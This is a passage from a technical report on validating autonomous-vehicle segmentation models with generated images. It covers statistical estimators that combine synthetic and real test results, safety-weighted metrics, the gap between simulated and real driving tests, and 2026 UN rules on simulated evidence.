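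With 700 further simulations, the variance formula would give a saving of nearly half at 0.72. The actual saving was smaller partly because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that are guaranteed to hold in small samples. They warn that the intervals in *Sim2Val* have no such guarantee, because the variance is estimated and may be too low. When they checked this using two versions of a simulator, one as the simulation and the other as reality, the *Sim2Val* intervals contained the true value less often as they added simulated trials.

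This matters for segmentation because dangerous errors are rare. If none of the 100 real images contains a missed pedestrian, the sample variance of the real error is zero. A program that doesn't handle this case would then report a miss rate of exactly 0%, with no uncertainty.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, uses almost the same estimator. In its original form, the plentiful measurements are a machine-learning model's guesses on unlabelled real data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, and notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight even if the guesses are biased. In work on robots, Badithela and colleagues replace the guesses with simulated trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does the same using Gaussian-splatting copies of real scenes.

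For testing a segmenter, the original form of the method may work better than synthetic images. Photographs of ordinary night streets are cheap, but masks are expensive to draw by hand. A team could take 10,000 unlabelled night photographs, have a larger segmenter draw the masks, and count the tested segmenter's errors against them. It would then label 100 of the photographs by hand to correct the result. Both sets are real photographs, so there is no domain gap between them. The main weakness is that the two segmenters may make the same mistakes. Error counts from the machine-drawn masks would then correlate less with those from the hand-drawn masks, and the method would save less labelling. The hand-drawn masks would still keep the estimate unbiased.

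Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also choose which examples to label. Their program is more likely to pick examples where the guess made without a label is predicted to be a poor guide to the true error, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven selection. They tested this on tables of numbers and on image classification.

Searches up to October 2026 found no published use of control variates or prediction-powered inference to estimate a segmenter's error. The closest work they found, *Performance Estimation for Supervised Medical Image Segmentation Models on Unlabeled Data* (2025), predicts a medical segmenter's Dice score, a metric closely related to IoU, without any masks. It reports a correlation of 0.956 with the real score on six datasets. If street images allowed a prediction that good for each image, 100 labelled photographs and 10,000 unlabelled ones would estimate the error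 as precisely as over 1,000 labelled ones. This is probably optimistic, because medical scans are much more uniform than streets.

### Filling a thin test set without pairs

*Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran et al., 2026) takes a simpler approach and adds generated images to the test set as if they were real. A vision-language model first sorts the test images by condition to identify which conditions are rare. A diffusion-based translation model then turns images of common conditions into images of rare ones, for example day into night.

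Their main driving test used object detectors on BDD100K, with 1,000 day images and only 100 night images. One detector had trained on day images alone and the other on day and night. The table gives their average precision on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test set | Trained on day | Trained on day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1,000 day, 100 night) | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| With generated night images added | 40.3 | 41.7 |
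| With real night images added | 42.7 | 44.3 |

On the original test set, the detector trained without night images scored slightly higher. Adding generated images reversed the ranking, as adding real ones did, but left both scores about 2.5 points too low. The team could not use the 100 real night images to correct this error because the generated images were not matched to them one to one.

Hashemi and colleagues also built test sets with 1,000 clear images and 100 rainy or snowy ones. For these, they report only the statistical check that their method applies before it accepts generated images. The check uses a network's features and has three parts besides FID:

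- Drift measures how far the generated images are from real images of the rare condition.
- Coverage is the radius around an image that contains at least 20 others, so a smaller value means that similar images are more plentiful.
- Completeness divides the feature space into boxes and gives the share that contain at least one image.

The generated images passed the check. Their drift from real rain was 0.06, compared with 0.40 for clear images, and their drift from real snow was 0.04, compared with 0.25. Yet they often differed from the clear images only in having a darker sky. The researchers measured drift with a network trained to recognise weather, because an ordinary pretrained one hardly distinguished the kinds of weather. Passing the check shows that the images resemble real rain by that network's measure, but not that they would affect a detector, let alone a segmenter, as real rain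 does.

The team's control experiment strengthens this doubt. They converted BDD100K's day images to night with a model trained on wildlife cameras, whose night pictures are mostly grey infrared. The converted images failed the check badly, with a drift of 0.95 compared with 0.51 for the unaltered day images. But the two detectors scored 36.6 and 40.9 on the converted images, close to their 35.4 and 41.1 on real night images. The check would have rejected images that worked about as well as the ones it accepted. The check did better for a classifier of wildlife photographs, where the mismatched images also gave misleading scores.

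The translation model had to learn from real images of the rare condition, taken from BDD100K's training set. The method can therefore add images to a small test set, but it cannot create a test set for a condition that nobody has photographed.

### Three thousand images without a miss

If a segmenter has no failures on 3,000 independent synthetic images, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, the 95% upper limit after n images without a failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure in the 3,000 images would raise the limit to 0.16%.

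The limit applies only to images this generator would make from the same supply of masks and prompts. If the generator never draws a wheelchair, or draws fog too thin, the 3,000 images contain no evidence about wheelchairs or thick fog. The images may also not be independent. GenVal would have to use each of the 500 Cityscapes validation masks six times to make 3,000 images. If the segmenter's success depended entirely on the street layout, there would be only 500 independent trials, and the limit would be 0.6%.

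The same arithmetic applies to real images, but they are slow to label. A hundred real images without a miss give an upper limit of 3% on the miss rate. Control variates can't lower that limit, because a sample with no real misses shows no correlation for them to use. Lowering it to 0.1% would require 3,000 real images without a miss, and labelling them would take one annotator almost six years at ACDC's rate.

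### Conditions with no real image

Without any real images of the condition, F is missing from the estimate and only the uncorrected synthetic error is left. A correction borrowed from conditions that do have real images can be badly wrong. In Cityscape-Adverse, convolutional networks scored 15 points lower on real rain than on edited rain and 4 points lower on real fog, but 18 points higher on real snow. The average correction is close to zero, so applying it to the edited night images would have predicted a score of about 55 on real night images, where the networks actually scored 15.8.

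A correlator trained on other conditions doesn't solve this. Luo and colleagues could train theirs on other types of scene, but they still needed pairs from the target scenes to fix the level.

Synthetic images of a flood can still suggest what to test. If a segmenter repeatedly labels generated floodwater "road", an engineer can look for the same error in the most similar real scenes, such as large puddles or a ford. Even a few news photographs of floods are worth labelling. However, ten without a failure would only put the upper limit on the failure rate at 26%, and that assumes they are a fair sample of flooded streets, which news photographs rarely are. A team could also flood part of a test track to a depth of a few centimetres, place dummies in the water and photograph them. It could then make matching synthetic images and measure the correlation between synthetic and real results for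 shallow water, but not for water deep enough to hide the kerb.

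## From image scores to a safety claim about a vehicle

Even a precise error rate for a segmenter does not measure how often a vehicle will crash. Missing a pedestrian who covers 200 pixels of a 2,048 by 1,024 image lowers pixel accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Labeling 20,000 pixels of sky "building" lowers it by a hundred times as much, but probably doesn't change how the car drives.

Whether the missed pedestrian is in danger depends on distance and speed. Suppose the camera shows an object one metre tall and 100 metres away as 20 pixels tall. A pedestrian at that distance is about 34 pixels tall and 10 wide, and the body fills perhaps 200 of those 340 pixels. To stop, a car travelling at speed v needs

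distance = v · t + v² / (2a),

where t is the delay before it brakes and a is the deceleration. With a delay of one second and hard braking on a dry road (7 m/s²), that is 28 metres at 50 km/h and 83 metres at 100 km/h. The slower car can miss the pedestrian for five seconds and still stop. The faster one has about 0.6 seconds to spare.

### Scores that weight errors by danger

A score can reflect danger by penalising some confusions more than others. *IDD-AW* (2023), a benchmark of Indian traffic in bad weather, does this with a metric called Safe mIoU. The metric arranges the classes in a tree, with "car" and "truck" close together and "person" and "road" far apart. When an error involves a safety-critical class, the penalty grows with the distance between the two classes. *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic* (2024) explains that the penalty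 also applies when a segmenter labels something harmless as a critical class, such as a patch of road as a pedestrian. On the example images in *IDD-AW*, Safe mIoU was more than 20% lower than mIoU.

The metric still counts pixels. If a test set contains a million "person" pixels, the distant pedestrian accounts for 0.02% of them, and a penalty ten times as large would raise its weight in the score only to 0.2%.

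Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, looked at where the wrong pixels are and whether they form a clump. Their test works as follows:

1. The tester marks a critical region of the image, such as the car's planned path, and may ignore errors outside it.
2. The program ignores wrong pixels on the border of an object if the segmenter gave them the class on the other side of the border. This assumes that the planning software keeps enough distance from objects to absorb such errors.
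3. The tester chooses the smallest object that matters and the greatest distance at which it matters, for example 50 metres. Together these give the size of a square window in pixels.
4. The program slides the window over the image. If the share of wrong pixels in any position exceeds a threshold, it rates the image unsafe.

With a window of 5 by 5 pixels and a threshold of 0.2, eight wrong pixels in one window are enough to raise the alarm (8/25, or 0.32). The program also has to try larger windows, because errors can look sparse in a small window and dense in a bigger one. In an example from the paper, no 2 by 2 window contains more than one wrong pixel (0.25), but a 3 by 3 window contains four (0.44). Only the larger window exceeds a threshold of 0.4.

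After a preliminary trial on Cityscapes, Cheng and colleagues concluded that a segmenter can be safe to deploy without labelling every pixel correctly. The test should suit generated images better than IoU does, since it doesn't penalise many of the small drawing errors that lower IoU for poles. But it treats all confusions alike, so a lorry labelled "bus" counts as much as a lorry labelled "road". The 50-metre limit also assumes a certain speed, and the test may pass an image in which the segmenter misses someone at 100 metres.

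The two methods would treat three typical errors quite differently:

| Error | Fall in pixel accuracy | Safe mIoU | Window test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 pixels of sky labelled "building" | 0.95 points | No extra penalty | Ignored if outside the critical region |
| A lorry of 5,000 pixels ahead labelled "bus" | 0.24 points | Small penalty | Unsafe |
| A pedestrian of 200 pixels ahead labelled "road" | 0.01 points | Large penalty per pixel, but few pixels | Depends on the chosen distance and threshold |

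A team could count the pedestrians that a segmenter misses within the car's stopping distance. This would require each pedestrian's distance from the car and the car's speed, which Cityscapes masks don't contain.

### Misses that last

Both metrics score one image at a time, while a car's camera records the same pedestrian in many frames. Suppose segmenters A and B each find 80% of the pedestrians in a set of still images. A finds every pedestrian within 40 metres and none beyond, while B misses 20% at every distance. At 50 km/h on a dry road, a car using A can stop in time.

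For B, the outcome depends on whether it keeps missing the same pedestrian from frame to frame, which still images can't show. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the same pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, or one second of video at ten frames per second, would be one in ten million. But if B misses pedestrians because they wear dark coats, it may miss the same person in every frame, and the car could hit one pedestrian in five.

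A synthetic test can also get this wrong if a generator edits each video frame separately. The fog may then differ slightly between frames, so that a pedestrian who would stay invisible in real fog appears now and then. The planning software would pick up the pedestrian from those frames, and the test would record a success that wouldn't happen on the road. A physical fog model with a fixed density and consistent depth avoids most of this flicker.

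### When image tests and driving tests disagree

In a closed-loop test, the driving software controls a real or simulated car, so its actions change what the camera sees next, which can't happen with a fixed set of photographs. If a segmenter puts the kerb half a metre too far to the right in one frame, the car can correct its course in the next. If it makes the same mistake in every frame, the car moves towards the kerb, and the camera's view is no longer like photographs taken from the middle of the lane. An error can therefore cause a collision even if it hardly changes the mIoU, and a large error may have no effect on the driving.

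*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies in which tests on fixed inputs and closed-loop tests disagreed about which inputs cause failures. Closed-loop simulators are also imperfect references. In other studies the paper cites, different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, repeating a test in the same simulator gave different results, and failures found in simulation only partly recurred on the physical vehicle.

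A team testing segmentation therefore has two gaps to measure. The first is between synthetic and real images, which most of the segmentation studies address. The second is between errors on images and failures of the car, and it would remain even if the test images were perfect photographs.

### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature from 2018 to May 2026 and classified 235 studies on the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce the gap, and 222 report a way to measure the gap or check the improvement. The most common targets are the realism of scenes and traffic (109 studies) and perception (105). Only seven studies tested a segmentation model.

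The researchers sorted the main metrics into four families: the output of the sensors or perception software, the behavior of the driving system, the motion of the vehicle, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies, about a quarter, use metrics from more than one family. Nine of these use at least three families, and three use all four. Even a study that uses several families may not connect them. For example, it could report an IoU and a collision rate without checking whether the collisions happened in the scenes with a low IoU.

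Including real content in a simulation does not show that its results are right. A tester can place a real car among virtual pedestrians, or give a segmenter real photographs with generated fog, but a comparison supports only the parts that the tester compared. Of the 55 studies whose reference for comparison was entirely real (scene, sensing and vehicle control), five relied on recordings and involved no experiment with a vehicle or other hardware. A recording can show whether a segmenter labels a street correctly, but not what happens after the car brakes.

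The mapping leaves out industrial reports, so developers may have better evidence than it shows. Its counts measure how often researchers use a method, not how well it works.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that pair simulated with physical runs and publish every combination of verdicts. An invented result for 200 scenes shows why the overall agreement isn't enough:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
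|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 10 | 4 |

The verdicts agree in 184 scenes, or 92%. But the simulation missed six of the ten real failures, and ten of its 14 alarms were false. Passing every scene without running a simulation would have produced higher agreement, at 95%. The researchers also want such benchmarks to separate routine scenes from those close to the pass mark. This is sensible, since including many empty roads can easily make agreement high.

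### What the rules ask of simulated evidence

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. They don't cover systems that only assist a driver. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, countries approved identical rules under two agreements. Parties to a 1958 agreement, which include Japan and most of Europe, will accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

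A UN official told AFP that he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, but the UN text carried in WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives roughly one month after adoption. The dates may refer to different agreements. January is more plausible for UN Regulation No. 185, the version under the 1958 agreement, because new regulations under that agreement usually take at least six months to enter into force.

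*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft rules as relying on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules don't set a single pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the evidence must include virtual, track and real-world tests. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, and that the system drives at least as well as a competent human.

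How to meet the criteria for simulation is less settled. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal from 10 June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A draft guidance document, which a UN working party was still reviewing in September 2026, explains how to assess credibility but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that participants at a workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in other vehicle regulations left open how to define levels of credibility and how to treat uncertainties and safety margins. The answers would determine how strongly a good score on a generated fog test supports a safety claim.

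The EU has had a similar requirement since 2022. Under Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, manufacturers seeking approval for fully automated vehicles must demonstrate the credibility of any toolchain they use for virtual tests. The assessment covers the tools' capabilities, their accuracy in reproducing reality, the soundness of their data and algorithms, the skills their users need, and their fitness for purpose. The UN's earlier guidelines on testing automated vehicles, as Lambertenghi and colleagues summarise them, recommend comparing virtual with physical tests and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared.

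ISO 21448 addresses hazards in a vehicle's design that can arise without anything breaking, such as when a camera works as designed but can't see through fog. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. Neither standard specifies what mIoU corresponds to an acceptable crash rate, so the manufacturer has to justify that link.

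The UN announcement refers to virtual testing tools in general, not to AI-generated images specifically. Siddartha Khastgir, who worked on the mechanism-parity studies described earlier, calls the regulation "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). On that reading, a diffusion model has to meet the same general standard as a graphics engine. But its limitations are harder to document because its developer can't list in advance every object it will draw badly, whereas the developer of a fog simulator can state that it uses one airlight for the whole image and therefore can't draw a foggy night. A UN reference document on AI, due in June 2027, may address this.

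Some virtual tests don't involve images at all. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars for consumers, requires manufacturers to validate the simulation model and confirm its results in physical tests. But its virtual procedure allows idealised perception, so the simulated car can receive the pedestrian's position directly. Such a test can show that the car brakes correctly when given that position, but not that its segmenter would have detected the pedestrian.

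### What developers would have to publish

Developers now present generated scenes as a way to test whole driving systems. Waymo, for example, has announced a world model that generates data for several sensors at once and lets the tester control the scene. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that testers should test such models from viewpoints outside the recorded drive and check whether other road users react plausibly, objects stay consistent over time and the sensors agree. A model that reproduces recorded drives well may still be wrong when the car brakes earlier than the recorded one did. The researchers also want developers to keep the evaluation data separate from the data used to train the driving software and the simulator.

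According to the mapping, NVIDIA's documentation for its Halos safety programme and a framework from Bosch relate the assessment of a simulation to the claim and decision it supports. That is a better basis than a general statement that the scenes are realistic. A table of paired verdicts for the condition in question would be most useful to someone outside the company. High agreement on clear days is weak evidence of agreement in fog, and high agreement on the car's path may depend more on its radar or lidar than on generated camera images.

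### Fog, glare and dust in real crashes

In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, citing four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The software relies on cameras and requires a driver's supervision. In one of the crashes, the car killed a pedestrian. Four crashes are too few to estimate a rate, and they don't establish that segmentation errors were the cause.

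The regulator set out to examine whether the software can detect poor visibility and respond to it properly, which is a different question from how many pedestrians it finds in fog. A car that cannot detect pedestrians beyond 20 metres can still be safe if it detects this limit and slows down. A tester using synthetic images would have to check whether the segmenter's confidence falls where the fog hides the road, and then whether the car slows down. A high mIoU on the parts that remain visible would not be evidence of either.

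### One claim, from generated image to road

A developer who wants to use generated images to support the claim that a car "detects pedestrians in dense fog at 40 metres" first needs to define dense fog. If a coat and the wall behind it differ by 80 brightness levels, the fog equation given earlier reduces that difference at 40 metres to 24 levels when visibility is 100 metres, and to 7 levels when it is 50 metres. A segmenter could easily pass in the first fog and fail in the second.

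The safety claim also needs a detection rate. If the claim is that the segmenter detects at least 99% of pedestrians, then by the rule of three the developer needs to test it on about 300 independent real pedestrians without a miss to have 95% confidence. Thirty photographs of each of ten dummies would not be enough, because the segmenter may find or miss a given dummy in all thirty.

Getting from the generated images to the road then takes seven inferences, each of which needs its own real measurement:

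| Inference | How it can fail | Real measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The image shows a pedestrian at 40 metres where the mask has one | The generator moves, changes or omits the pedestrian | Blind relabelling of a sample of images, and laser or stereo distances from the source photographs |
| The fog has the stated visibility | The prompt "dense fog" has no unit | Photographs of targets at known distances, with a visibility meter beside them |
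| The segmenter reacts to generated fog as it does to real fog | The generated fog lacks an effect that causes misses, or adds one | Photographs of the same people or dummies in clear air and in measured fog, with synthetic twins |
| The tested cases represent the pedestrians and fog that the car will meet | The test has no children, dark coats or foggy nights | Records of road users, light and visibility on the intended routes |
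| Detection in one image means detection in time | The segmenter misses the same person in frame after frame | Video of complete approaches in real fog |
| A timely detection makes the car stop | The planner discards the detection, or the road is too slippery | Braking tests of the whole car with a dummy in measured fog |
| Results from the track hold on public roads | Traffic, dirt on the lens or a different kind of fog | Trials on the road and monitoring after approval |

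Automated label validators can help with the first inference, but they can't establish the distance. A fog chamber seems the obvious solution for the second, provided that someone measures the fog rather than relying on the chamber's setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements of artificial rain at PAVIN, a French fog and rain facility, where settings of 50, 101 and 175 mm/h produced about 39, 83 and 139 mm/h. An error of similar size would matter in fog. If a chamber set to a visibility of 50 metres produced 60, the contrast between coat and wall at 40 metres would be about 50% higher than the developer assumed.

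The third inference is the hardest to support with images alone. The developer could photograph 100 dummies in measured fog, generate a twin of each scene from its clear photograph, and record both kinds of disagreement. If the segmenter misses 12 dummies in the photographs and only three in the twins, the generated fog is too easy, however convincing it looks. Agreement would be encouraging, but Safaei and colleagues point out that the same output doesn't prove that the model relied on the same evidence. The segmenter might recognise the dummy by its outline in generated fog and by its stand in the chamber. Repeating the test with walking people, or with dummies without visible stands, would help check for this.

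With these pairs, the developer could also use control variates, as in Sim2Val, to make the estimate more precise. But the estimate would still cover only the fog and people in the chamber, not the foggy nights that the chamber sessions left out.

Even a correct detection at 40 metres may come too late. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s² and a delay of one second, a car at 50 km/h stops in 38 metres. If the planner waits for five matching frames at ten frames per second before acting on a detection, the car travels another 7 metres and stops in 45. The developer would have to limit the speed in such fog to about 45 km/h, shorten the wait, or show that the segmenter detects pedestrians further away, and none of these steps would change the mIoU on generated fog images.

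The claim also needs rechecking when the vehicle changes. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that retraining the driving software or changing a sensor can invalidate some of the earlier evidence and leave the rest usable. If the developer retrains the segmenter, the visibility readings and the records of foggy routes remain valid, but the results for the dummies don't, because the new segmenter may respond differently to real and generated fog. Running it on the stored photographs and twins takes only minutes, but if it detects pedestrians later or less steadily than the old one, the developer will have to repeat the braking tests too.
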